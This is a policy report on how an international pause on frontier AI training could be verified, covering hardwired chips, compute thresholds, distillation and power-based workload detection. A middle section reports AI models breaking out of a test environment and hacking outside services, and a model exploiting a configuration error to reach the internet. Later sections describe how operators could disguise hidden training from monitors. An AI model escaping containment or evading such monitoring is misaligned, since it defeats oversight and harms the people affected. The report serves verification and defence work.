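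The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can verify that the other is doing so. It doesn't assume that they trust each other. Holliday thinks the United States could pause alone for a while, though not for the full ten years, and that this might interest China. Fithian says that if one of the two countries refused and openly kept building, the others could only slow it down. The plan therefore explains how two willing rivals could check on each other, but not how they would become willing. Holliday says political willingness may be the hardest part.

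### How long the changeover would take

The op-ed gives no timetable for phasing out the old chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart (2024) rate the feasibility of inference-only chips as medium, expect them to take one to four years to develop, and list them among the mechanisms whose development has to start early. Once the chips are developed, factories would need time to produce enough to replace the existing stock. By comparison, Petrie and Aarne expect their auditable processor to take roughly four to eight years to displace unmodified hardware.

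Until then, the existing GPUs would have to serve the world's customers without training anything new, so inspectors would need to check what the GPUs were doing. Connecting them only in small groups would help. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and very slow links to the outside. The outside links could carry text to users but would be too slow to exchange the corrections that training produces.

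Adding inference-only chips would not by itself end the danger from existing chips that can train models. If the world's AI computing capacity doubled every year and all the new chips were inference-only, the training-capable chips would provide only an eighth of the capacity after three years. But there would still be as many of them as at the start, and a secret training run depends on how many there are. Someone would have to destroy them, store them under seal or keep them under inspection until they wore out.

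Stopping production has an advantage over limiting only training runs. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a pause in which two countries obey the rules but keep adding computing capacity. A country that later cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, even though neither side's models have improved. Under a hardwired pause, the added capacity would be little use for training.

### Could an inference-only chip train after all?

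Holliday says that an inference-only chip would restrict certain operations that training needs. Engineers can't do this just by leaving out one kind of calculation, because the backward step of training, like inference, consists of multiplying tables of numbers. A programmable chip that can multiply any two tables quickly can in principle do both.

Chips for running models could be designed to make training inefficient. A chip for generating tokens can have a lot of memory bandwidth and little arithmetic capacity, and its links to other chips can be too slow to exchange the corrections used in training. Low numerical precision is another barrier, but a less dependable one. Google's first AI chip, in 2015, calculated only with 8-bit whole numbers and was impractical for training. Developers have since learned to do most of their training calculations with 8-bit numbers in another format,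 and DeepSeek trained V3 that way. Scher and Thiergart warn that some current inference chips could be repurposed for training.

Making inference-only chips 90% slower at training than current training chips might not be enough to prevent large training runs. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship, on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. If an inference-only chip trained at 10% of the speed of those chips, the same run would take more than a million of them to finish in the same time. At 1%, it would take more than ten million. After a few years of unrestricted production, it might be ordinary for a large country to have a million inference-only chips. An inspector would also have to consider mixed fleets, in which permitted chips generate the attempts for reinforcement learning and a smaller number of hidden GPUs adjust the weights.

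Holliday suggests a stronger restriction than a speed penalty, which is to make chips that run only approved models that have passed safety standards. Software or a secure part of the chip would have to enforce this, and a government with physical possession of millions of chips could try to defeat it. The strongest version stores the model's weights in the chip's wiring, so that nobody can change them after manufacture.

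### Taalas and the model that cannot be updated

Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, announced such a chip in February 2026. Its HC1 contains Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion weights, etched permanently into 815 square millimetres of silicon. Taalas claims the chip generates about 17,000 tokens per second for one user, 74 times as many as an H200, and draws roughly 200 watts. AI Central's *Hardwired* notes that nobody had published independent tests. Taalas had compressed most of the weights to 3 bits, which makes the model's answers worse.

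The HC1 needs neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging, so governments could restrict both without stopping its production. But a chip that lacks them may still be able to train models. Cerebras's chips, for example, also keep the weights in on-chip memory and can be used for training.

A model with 400 billion weights would fill about 50 chips with the HC1's capacity. AI Central stresses that Taalas had not yet shown it could spread a large model over many chips efficiently. But the idea has attracted others, including a group from Chinese research institutes and the chip company Cambricon, which proposed its own design in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025).

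A commercial objection to the chip is that it becomes obsolete when a better model appears. Taalas says it only has to change two of about 100 layers of wiring and can ship cards with a new model within two months. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday add that a pause would remove much of the problem, because no new frontier models would replace the etched ones. This holds as long as buyers expect the pause to last. Buyers who thought it might collapse in two years would prefer chips that could run newer models.

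*Exstill* (2026) proposes a commercial compromise, in which the chip has a fixed model architecture (the structure of its calculations) but the owner can load new weights. This avoids most of the obsolescence but weakens the control, because the chip would also run a secretly trained model of the same architecture unless something else checked the weights.

Fixed weights also create a safety problem, because a developer can't correct them if users discover that an approved model can be tricked into helping with cyberattacks. The HC1 has a small amount of rewritable memory for adapters, which are extra weights that modify the model's behaviour. Developers could use adapters to repair the model, but a chip's owner could also load ones that remove its safety training. Somebody could train those on a few GPUs, far below the scale that monitoring for a pause on frontier training is meant to detect.

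### Hidden chips and better algorithms

Fithian thinks governments could find the great majority of existing chips, because chips are expensive and companies create records when they buy them and claim tax deductions. That is plausible for chips owned by companies, but a government that wanted to hide its own would control the tax records and could start hiding chips before the agreement was signed.

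The larger the stock of chips, the more accurate a census must be. If the world had 10 million training-capable accelerators, a census that missed 1% would miss 100,000, about the number that Fithian gives as a minimum for Astra. At the Rokkasho reprocessing plant, an uncertainty of 1% similarly amounts to ten significant quantities of plutonium. But the missing accelerators would probably not all belong to one owner, and whoever collected them would need to power and connect them for months unnoticed. The hidden stock would also shrink as chips failed, whereas plutonium-239 barely decays in a human lifetime. When Meta trained a large Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faults in the GPUs and their memory interrupted the run 220 times in 54 days. That is about one fault a year for every eleven chips, although many of the faults may have been repairable.

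Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue that an evader would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to get well beyond Astra, and would have to disguise the work the whole time. They acknowledge that hiding becomes easier as training methods improve, and they make the length of the pause depend on how fast that happens. Suppose a run takes 100,000 chips today. If better methods cut that number by 20% a year, the same run would take about 10,700 chips after ten years. If they halved it every year, it would take about 100, which fit in two racks. A ten-year pause is therefore realistic only if efficiency improves slowly, or if the evader must go so far beyond today's models that the training would be hard to hide even with the better methods.

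Existing models could contribute to those savings. Holliday says that inference-only chips would block recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system trains a better successor, whether a person or a model ran the training. But an approved model could still work out better training methods, which its owner could keep until the pause ended or use on hidden GPUs. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes allowing inference while limiting training, on the grounds that existing systems are not catastrophically dangerous. If dangerous systems appeared, its plan would monitor inference for prohibited work, including AI research, and extend inspection to small clusters that could run those systems. That monitoring would remove the main benefit of inference-only chips, which is that nobody has to watch what they are used for.

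Restricting training chips would also harm civilian work, because companies, hospitals and weather services train specialised models on the same GPUs. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday propose internationally governed "scientific preserves" where researchers could use training-capable chips openly. They also warn that the owners of the last approved frontier models could become monopolists unless governments regulated them. A country without such a company would depend on foreign models for a decade, much as most countries depend on foreign enrichment, but it would have only a few suppliers and no legal way to catch up.

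### Results on the five tests

The results differ between today's GPUs and inference-only chips, which are still mostly proposals.

| Test | Today's GPUs | Inference-only chips |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctness | Weak. The same chip trains models, processes prompts and generates text. | Strong if the weights are etched into the chip. Partial if owners can load or program them. |
| Countability | Good for new chips, which come from a few factories. Uncertain for chips already sold. | Good at the factory, but inspectors would still have to find the old GPUs. |
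| Dispensability | Poor while inference depends on them. | Good for users of existing models, who could give up training-capable chips. Poor for anyone who needs new or specialised ones. |
| Meaningful threshold | Weak. Export limits are negotiated or chosen numbers, and the United States has moved them repeatedly. | Clear for etched weights. Otherwise a matter of how slowly the chip trains. |
| Warning time | Short if the owner already has a large cluster, since switching it to training needs no new hardware. | Months or more for a run on hidden GPUs, and less as training methods improve. |

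## Very large training runs as the step to restrict

Governments that can't keep training chips apart from other chips could instead restrict the largest training runs. A frontier training run is the closest thing in AI to enriching uranium for a bomb, because few organisations can carry one out, it takes months, and all later uses of the model depend on it. But the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling, and developers have found several ways to improve a model after a large run or without one.

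### The case for the large run

OpenAI built GPT-6 Astra on its largest training run so far, with more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If each GPU sustained 400 trillion FLOP per second, 100,000 of them would perform about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in five months, and newer chips can do several times as much. Renting that many GPUs for five months at $3 an hour each would cost about $1.1 billion. Only a handful of companies and governments can spend that much on one training run, so a regulator would have few developers to oversee.

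A limit on training also affects every later use of the model at once. A regulator who waited until release would have to watch millions of users, and would lose control altogether if the developer published the weights or someone stole them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats restricting training, inference and post-training as separate capacities that a government might need. It argues that if dangerous systems already exist, the government has to concentrate on inference, and limits on training help less.

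The largest runs are also hard to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from MIRI with commentary. It says that the size and power use of a cluster with the capacity of 100,000 H100s should make it detectable, and that intelligence services could probably find clusters equivalent to around 10,000 H100s. At 400 trillion FLOP per second per chip, a cluster of 10,000 would need about nine and a half months for a run of 10^26 FLOP, but less than three days for one of 10^24. An agreement that relied on spotting large buildings would have to set its limit high, because a lower limit would require inspectors to find much smaller clusters.

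### Thresholds in law and in a draft treaty

Several laws already refer to the size of the training run:

| Rule | FLOP | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The developer must assess and reduce the risk and report serious incidents. |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10^26 | Developers must report critical safety incidents, and large ones must publish a safety framework. |
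| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 | Similar duties |
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10^22 | Inspectors must approve the run in advance. |
| | 10^23, for post-training | Ban |
| | 10^24, for any run | Ban |

None of the three laws forbids a training run of any size. The threshold only determines which developers get regulators' attention, and a rough number is good enough for that, because a mistake means some unnecessary reporting or one model that nobody examines. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects the European number to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives officials with limited resources a specific cutoff. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold for the same treatment, and has to update the criteria as the technology changes.

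Legislators have also tried to define what counts towards the total. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. Caputo doubts that "cumulative" computation, the phrase in the European Act, covers newer methods unless courts stretch its meaning. The Act's preamble answers part of his objection, since it includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, but not the computation customers use when they run the finished model.

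MIRI's draft would go much further. Before starting a run above 10^22 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and an estimate of the total computation, and give officials supervised access to its data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only training methods from an agreed list. Outside monitored sites, nobody could connect more computing capacity than 16 H100s provide. At full rated speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, or 18 days at a more realistic 400 trillion FLOP per second each.

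The ban at 10^24 FLOP would cover runs of a size that companies have already completed. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek's V3 model at 3 × 10^24, and they chose a lower limit to allow for better methods. They add a still lower limit for post-training because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of these models. Nobody can recall those files, but governments could still prevent large modifications to them. The owner of such a model resembles a state with a stock of low-enriched uranium, because most of the work is already done.

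Under the draft, people could keep using today's models, and officials could allow larger runs for purposes such as self-driving cars or medicine. Scher and colleagues admit that the world would give up some beneficial abilities. If governments had capped training runs in 2023 at the size of GPT-4's, which outside analysts estimate at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, customers would have kept GPT-4 and gained any improvements that better methods allowed, but they would have missed every model that depended on a larger run. A country that does without reprocessing knows roughly what it is giving up, but nobody can quantify the value of models that don't exist yet, so it is hard to say how dispensable large runs are.

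### A limit that wears away

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do. They use computation as a stand-in because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They also say nobody knows what size of run would produce dangerous abilities. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to defining a limit in FLOP, but think measurable limits on abilities still need significant work.

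A FLOP threshold doesn't mark a change in kind as critical mass does. In 2020 OpenAI researchers found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as the computation C increases:

error ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computation reduces the error by about 11%. Training runs of 0.9 × 10^26 and 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP fall on opposite sides of California's threshold, but their errors differ by about 1%.

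Particular skills can appear more suddenly than the average error suggests. Caputo notes that models sometimes show abilities that nobody predicted from their training. A dangerous skill, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon, may well first appear at a certain size of run, but nobody can name that size in advance, and it would depend on the skill and the training method.

Better methods also reduce the computation that a given ability requires. Nobody has found a floor for AI like uranium's 5.4% enrichment, below which no bomb design works. If efficiency improves by a factor g every year, then:

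FLOP needed after t years = FLOP needed today ÷ g^t

An ability that requires 10^26 FLOP today will require 10^26 ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, after three years if efficiency triples every year. If efficiency improves sixfold every year, the ability will require 10^26 ÷ 216, or about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is less than half of MIRI's limit. The last column of this table assumes 16 H100s running for a year at 400 trillion FLOP per second each.

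| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after three years | Time until the run fits under 10^24 FLOP | Time until 16 H100s could do it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 7.8 years | 10.6 years |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.2 years | 5.6 years |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.6 years | 3.5 years |

The estimate of a threefold yearly gain comes from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing. They found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Their 95% interval ran from five to 14 months, or yearly gains of 5.3 to 1.8 times. They measured only how well models predict text. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, guessed that the yearly gain was about fourfold. The gain for skills such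 as programming could be higher than for text prediction, because developers have also learned to improve those skills through reinforcement learning.

Progress has also been uneven. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, by itself reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues worry that another such advance could undermine an agreement with little warning.

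However, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in 2025 that much of the measured gain came from methods that help mainly in large runs, and that small models had improved far more slowly. If they are right, a secret project with few chips would benefit less than the table implies. A pause would probably also slow the gains, because developers test new methods in experiments that need a lot of computing. A yearly factor of two to six is a reasonable estimate for recent years but a poor guide to gains under a ban.

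Scher and colleagues conclude that a fixed limit on training can't last unless governments also restrict research into better training methods. Otherwise, if training became three times as efficient each year, inspectors would have to monitor clusters a third as large each year, until they were monitoring ordinary home computers.

### Improving a model without a larger run

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had probably used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which it had released about five months earlier. But GPT-5 was the more capable model. OpenAI had put more effort into post-training, where a modest amount of computation was bringing large gains. A regulator ranking the two models by the size of their training runs would probably have placed the less capable one higher.

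Caputo warned in January 2025 that laws based on the size of the initial training run would become less effective. Developers were running short of fresh text, and the leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs. He was only partly right, since OpenAI later produced Astra with its largest run yet. Large runs still matter, but they are now one of several ways to make a model more capable.

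The final training run also uses only part of a developer's computing. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. A limit on the size of each run would allow most of those experiments to continue.

Reinforcement learning is especially hard to classify. American developers now spend more than half of their computing on it and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, a reprint from The Economist. Much of this work is inference, because the model has to generate the attempts that it learns from. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per weight and training on it takes 6, so generation accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic if the developer trains on every attempt. It takes up much more of the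 chips' time. Suppose that they reach 5% of their top speed when generating and 40% when training:

time generating : time training = 2 ÷ 0.05 : 6 ÷ 0.40 = 40 : 15

Generation then takes about 73% of the time. It takes even more if the developer discards some of the attempts.

A reinforcement learning run also has no natural beginning or end. The developer can stop it, change the tasks and resume weeks later. Ten rounds of 9 × 10^22 FLOP would each stay under MIRI's limit for post-training, although together they would total nine times that limit. Governments can prevent such splitting by adding up all the computation used to train and modify a model, as California does. They then have to rely on the developer's records, much as nuclear inspectors rely on a plant's accounts.

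Extra computation at inference can replace some training. Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem in 5% of its attempts, and a test can identify a correct solution. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. This improvement adds nothing to the training total because the weights have not changed. The method needs a reliable test, which is often available in programming and mathematics but usually not in fields such as military planning. Scher and colleagues regard the growing use of inference as an early sign that their agreement could become inadequate if governments wait too long.

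### Distillation

Distillation can transfer useful skills with far less computation than any of these thresholds. The Hindustan Times article describes a small model that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples generated by its most powerful model. The small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the small model had 32 billion weights, one training pass would take about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a tenth of the level at which MIRI would start monitoring. At $3 per GPU-hour, that pass would cost about $1,600, excluding the cost of generating the examples. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered distilled versions of frontier models, but only if the computing cost more than $5 million.

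Nuclear power has no equivalent of distillation, because a customer can't recover enriched uranium from electricity. But AI customers receive the raw material for distillation whenever a model answers them. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, points out that distillation has many authorised uses, such as making smaller versions of a company's own models. The dispute is about developers who collect answers from a competitor's model without permission.

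*China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, by Wildeford and Bearman, reports that in early 2026 Anthropic found more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The company attributed them to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In September it reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months.

Analysts disagree about how much distillation has helped. The Institute for Progress, in an estimate reported by ChinaTalk, says the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing capacity as the Chinese ones, which by itself would give them a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation recovers about six and a half of those months. The remaining gap would be close to Epoch AI's figure of seven months for how far Chinese models have trailed on average. Saif Khan of the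 Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington arrives at a similar proportion, as he thinks a present gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation.

The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it seems, because the institute had little direct evidence for calibrating its estimate. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that answers from frontier models give a new model a good start on reasoning, but thinks commentators have exaggerated their importance. The China analyst Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and that Chinese developers have published genuine innovations. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, for which Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents, describes distillation as a way to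 preserve selected skills in smaller, cheaper systems, which cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

Anthropic makes the stronger claim that Chinese developers have stayed close only through talent, loopholes in export controls and large-scale distillation. It competes with those developers and wants the American government to act against distillation, so it benefits if people believe the larger estimates.

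New defences may provide a better test of how much distillation helps Chinese developers. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect organised collection of their outputs. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers are getting 90 to 99% less data, although it expects them to find ways around the new measures. If distillation was keeping Chinese models six months closer to American ones, they should start to fall further behind. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported that the gap might grow to about nine months. But the United States was also restricting the chips that Chinese developers could rent elsewhere in Asia, so it would be hard to tell how much of any wider gap was due to the defences.

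Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, reportedly banned his company's AI researchers from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* relays a Chinese press account that he thought copying could keep closing the gap with competitors but made it difficult to overtake them. This is encouraging for a worldwide cap on large runs, because distillation mainly spreads abilities that some model already has, although a developer could still go further by adding reinforcement learning. Distillation is a more serious problem for a rule that binds only some countries or companies, because developers outside the rule can distill the models it allows.

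### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

In August and September 2026, OpenAI twice had to decide which parts of its own work to stop. In July, its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, along with four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In early August, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because of the model's cyber capabilities, although Astra had not taken part in the July attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

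Over the next two months OpenAI stopped more and more kinds of work:

| Period | What OpenAI stopped | How it drew the line |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | By method and purpose |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run | By method and size |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, and running them with tools | By the model's ability |

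A developer with full access to its own records can evidently distinguish these activities. During the August pause, OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and evaluations, partly to test its safeguards. All the training it named was reinforcement learning, the kind outsiders would find hardest to tell apart from ordinary use.

The September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI paused more than training. A model that can use tools may attack other computers whether or not anyone is training it, and the July attack happened during a test. A government with the power to stop only training could not have prevented that test or a similar one.

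OpenAI was trying to contain its models, however, not to limit how capable they became. A government that wanted to limit capability might stop the largest runs and leave small evaluations alone. OpenAI also chose the boundaries itself and is the main source on whether it kept to them, so the episode gives little evidence of whether rival countries could verify such a pause.

OpenAI's pause also does not show what a developer would lose in a long halt. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest reinforcement learning run. The second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI used the time to repair weaknesses that its own agents had found when it told them to try to escape. It then resumed training without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI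 resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Pausing was relatively easy because the chips, weights and staff stayed in place. For the same reason, a country could quickly abandon an agreed pause, just as it could restart centrifuges it had switched off but not dismantled.

### Results on the five tests

| Test | Result for very large training runs |
|---|---|
| Distinctness | Partial. The first large run differs from serving customers, but reinforcement learning consists largely of generating text. |
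| Countability | Good for a developer with complete records. Weaker for outsiders, who also have to agree on which computation counts. |
| Dispensability | Good for people who are content with existing models. Poor for anyone who wants the abilities of larger ones. |
| Meaningful threshold | Weak. Ability rises smoothly on average, and better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level. |
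| Warning time | Months for a run of Astra's size. Days or weeks for smaller runs on a large cluster, and almost none once somebody has a dangerous model's weights. |

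## Inspecting a cluster: can permitted and forbidden work be told apart?

If two governments agreed to limit training runs, each would have to check what the other's data centres were doing. They could not rely on the operators' records alone, because an operator that broke the rules would also falsify them. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem and solve much of it by measuring material. AI inspectors would have to measure computing and also tell training apart from the ordinary work of serving customers.

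### A balance of chip-hours

The material balance that inspectors use for plutonium works because matter is conserved: plutonium that has left the tanks must be somewhere else. A calculation leaves nothing behind to weigh, and a chip that took part in a forbidden training run last month looks the same as one that sat idle. But a chip can do only so much work in an hour, so inspectors can draw up a balance of capacity:

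unexplained chip-hours = registered chips × hours − chip-hours of verified work − chip-hours of verified idleness

Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The operator records what each chip does, inspectors check the record, and the operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. The accounting starts from a register of chips. Inspectors could compile one by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to show whether anyone removes them. Timing a future chip's replies to signals from servers in known places could also show roughly where the chip is. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means that the chip is close to the server. This method fails if somebody extracts the secret key that the chip uses to sign its replies.

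A gap in these records does lasting damage because nobody can go back and measure what a cluster calculated last year. Inspectors who return to a uranium store after a year can still weigh what is there.

Inspectors can't detect the copying of model weights by checking for missing material, because copying leaves the original in place. Compute accounting can help show that nobody trained a forbidden model, but not who has copies of an existing one.

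### How much a 1% error hides

Take a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, each with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, about that of an H100. In training, suppose that they sustain 40% of it:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

The same calculation gives the time that a hidden run would take on smaller or larger numbers of chips:

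| Chips available for a hidden run | Number | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole cluster | 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 5% of the cluster | 5,000 | 58 days | 1.6 years |
| 1% of the cluster | 1,000 | 290 days | 7.9 years |
| 1% of the chips operating worldwide at the end of 2025 | 160,000 | 1.8 days | 18 days |
| The same, if the world stock triples | 480,000 | 14 hours | 6 days |

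If one cluster's accounts are off by 1%, a hidden training run would need only 29 days to exceed the limit of 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft agreement. The same error would hardly matter under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, because the chips would probably wear out before the run reached it. Errors this large can arise without any hidden chips. For example, an operator that trains at 42% of top speed but reports 40% frees almost 5% of the cluster's time for unreported work.

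The last two rows of the table use a worldwide estimate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025 and were running about 16 million. The total had tripled in a year, and Epoch expected it to grow about as fast in 2026. One per cent of the operating stock is 160,000 chips, which is more than OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts that capacity at about 103,000 H100s. A worldwide register therefore has to be much more accurate than the accounts of any one cluster, unless the missing chips belong to many owners.

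Outsiders are far from 1% today. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% confidence intervals that typically extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming owners, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. It had identified the buildings that house only 15% of the chips, though it was looking only for large buildings.

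Governments could do better because they have access to sales and tax records. They would also have an easy start, since five American companies owned 71% of the computing capacity that Epoch AI tracked in late 2025. Finding the rest is much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. They expect the search for hidden clusters to fail before the monitoring of known clusters does, because inspectors can switch off a known site as a last resort.

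### Recognising training from the current a chip draws

Each training cycle ends with a weight update, which inference does not have. During the update, the chip mostly moves data to and from memory, which changes the current it draws.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 17 language models and 25 other workloads, five seconds at a time, and trained a classifier to sort the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work. It was right 97% of the time on models it had not been trained on. They then disguised training as inference in four ways. The classifier caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, even when it had not been trained on that disguise. It caught only 48 to 88% under the fourth, but adding a rule aimed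 at the weight update raised this to at least 98%. They wrote that rule after studying the disguise, and a real operator could respond with a new one. The new disguise would also slow the operator's training, as the four tested did by 28 to 69%.

Another method uses the chip's own counters. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) classifies work from nine readings taken once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. Taking these readings doesn't slow the chip down, whereas a more detailed profiling tool can make the same work take more than ten times as long. According to Gargiulo and Kulp, the classifier was about 98% accurate overall but only 43% accurate on the disguise that was hardest to detect. The method's greater weakness is that the operator controls the software that reports the readings and could send false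 ones.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reversed the approach by recording the permitted work and flagging anything that differed from it, so inspectors would not have to guess how an operator might disguise training. The check flagged at least 99.9% of the training samples, including those disguised in five different ways. In continuous monitoring it caught all 188 hidden episodes, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to combine the signals from many chips before acting on any of them.

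Kimpson also found that the check can fail unnoticed. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording the permitted work, the check can later classify training as normal and raise no alarm. Inspectors can test the check by running some known training themselves, but one form of corrupted recording passes that test, so they would need close control of the cluster on the day of the recording.

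These experiments are encouraging but small. Gargiulo and Kulp used a single chip, as did Kimpson, whose model had only 168 million weights. Both studies tested ordinary training, not reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference.

### Watching a whole data centre

A probe on every chip would be expensive, and a meter on the building's power supply would be simpler. When thousands of chips train one model, they calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Chips serving customers have no common rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a building and wrote software to follow the rhythm as it drifted. When the operator did not hide the training, the software detected at least 96% of runs within five minutes, with false alarms in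 1% of the observations without training. At that rate, one building would produce about three false alarms a day.

The researchers then tried eight ways of hiding training from the software. The most effective concealed it in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the software still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small training experiments, the same disguise required roughly two to four times as much computing to reach the same result, which an operator with many spare chips might accept. The study used only simulated power data, and the software would also flag any other machinery with a similar power cycle. Operators also have an innocent reason to smooth out their power use, because large swings in demand cause trouble for the electricity grid.

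All of these methods identify the kind of work. A limit in FLOP also requires inspectors to know the amount, which power use measures poorly. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from the energy that a cluster uses:

total energy = (declared operations × energy per declared operation) + (hidden operations × energy per hidden operation) + overhead

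Inspectors can measure the cluster's total energy use, and the operator tells them how many operations the declared work took. They don't know the energy used per operation, which depends on the number format, the clock speed and even the values the chip multiplies. The operator controls all of these, so it can do the declared work efficiently, let inspectors believe it was inefficient, and use the energy saved for hidden work.

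The researchers used measurements on Nvidia's older A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work a power record cannot rule out, as a share of what the machine could do at top speed in the declared number format. In the worst case the share is 116%, which exceeds 100% because hidden work may use a faster format. This bound is deliberately pessimistic, but the researchers also constructed a schedule that hid at least 41%. Training typically runs at about 40% of top speed, so a power meter alone could miss as much calculation as an entire training run on the same cluster, if the hidden operations were of a useful kind.

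The bound falls to 5.9% if inspectors can also re-run the declared work under the conditions they observed and impose several further restrictions. At 5.9% of top speed, the cluster of 100,000 chips could still perform 10^25 FLOP in about 20 days, or 10^26 in about 196. A power meter is therefore better for detecting training than for counting FLOP.

### Limiting links, tapping networks and repeating work

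Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical by limiting the connections between groups of chips, which would require them to examine the wiring but not the code. Suppose each group of 128 accelerators in Scher and Thiergart's example can send only 10 megabytes a second to the outside. At four bytes per token, that is 2.5 million tokens a second, more than enough to serve a large model. But the 800 gigabytes of corrections for a model with 400 billion weights would take about 22 hours to send, and a long run may need a million such exchanges. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could impose such limits with minor changes to existing equipment.

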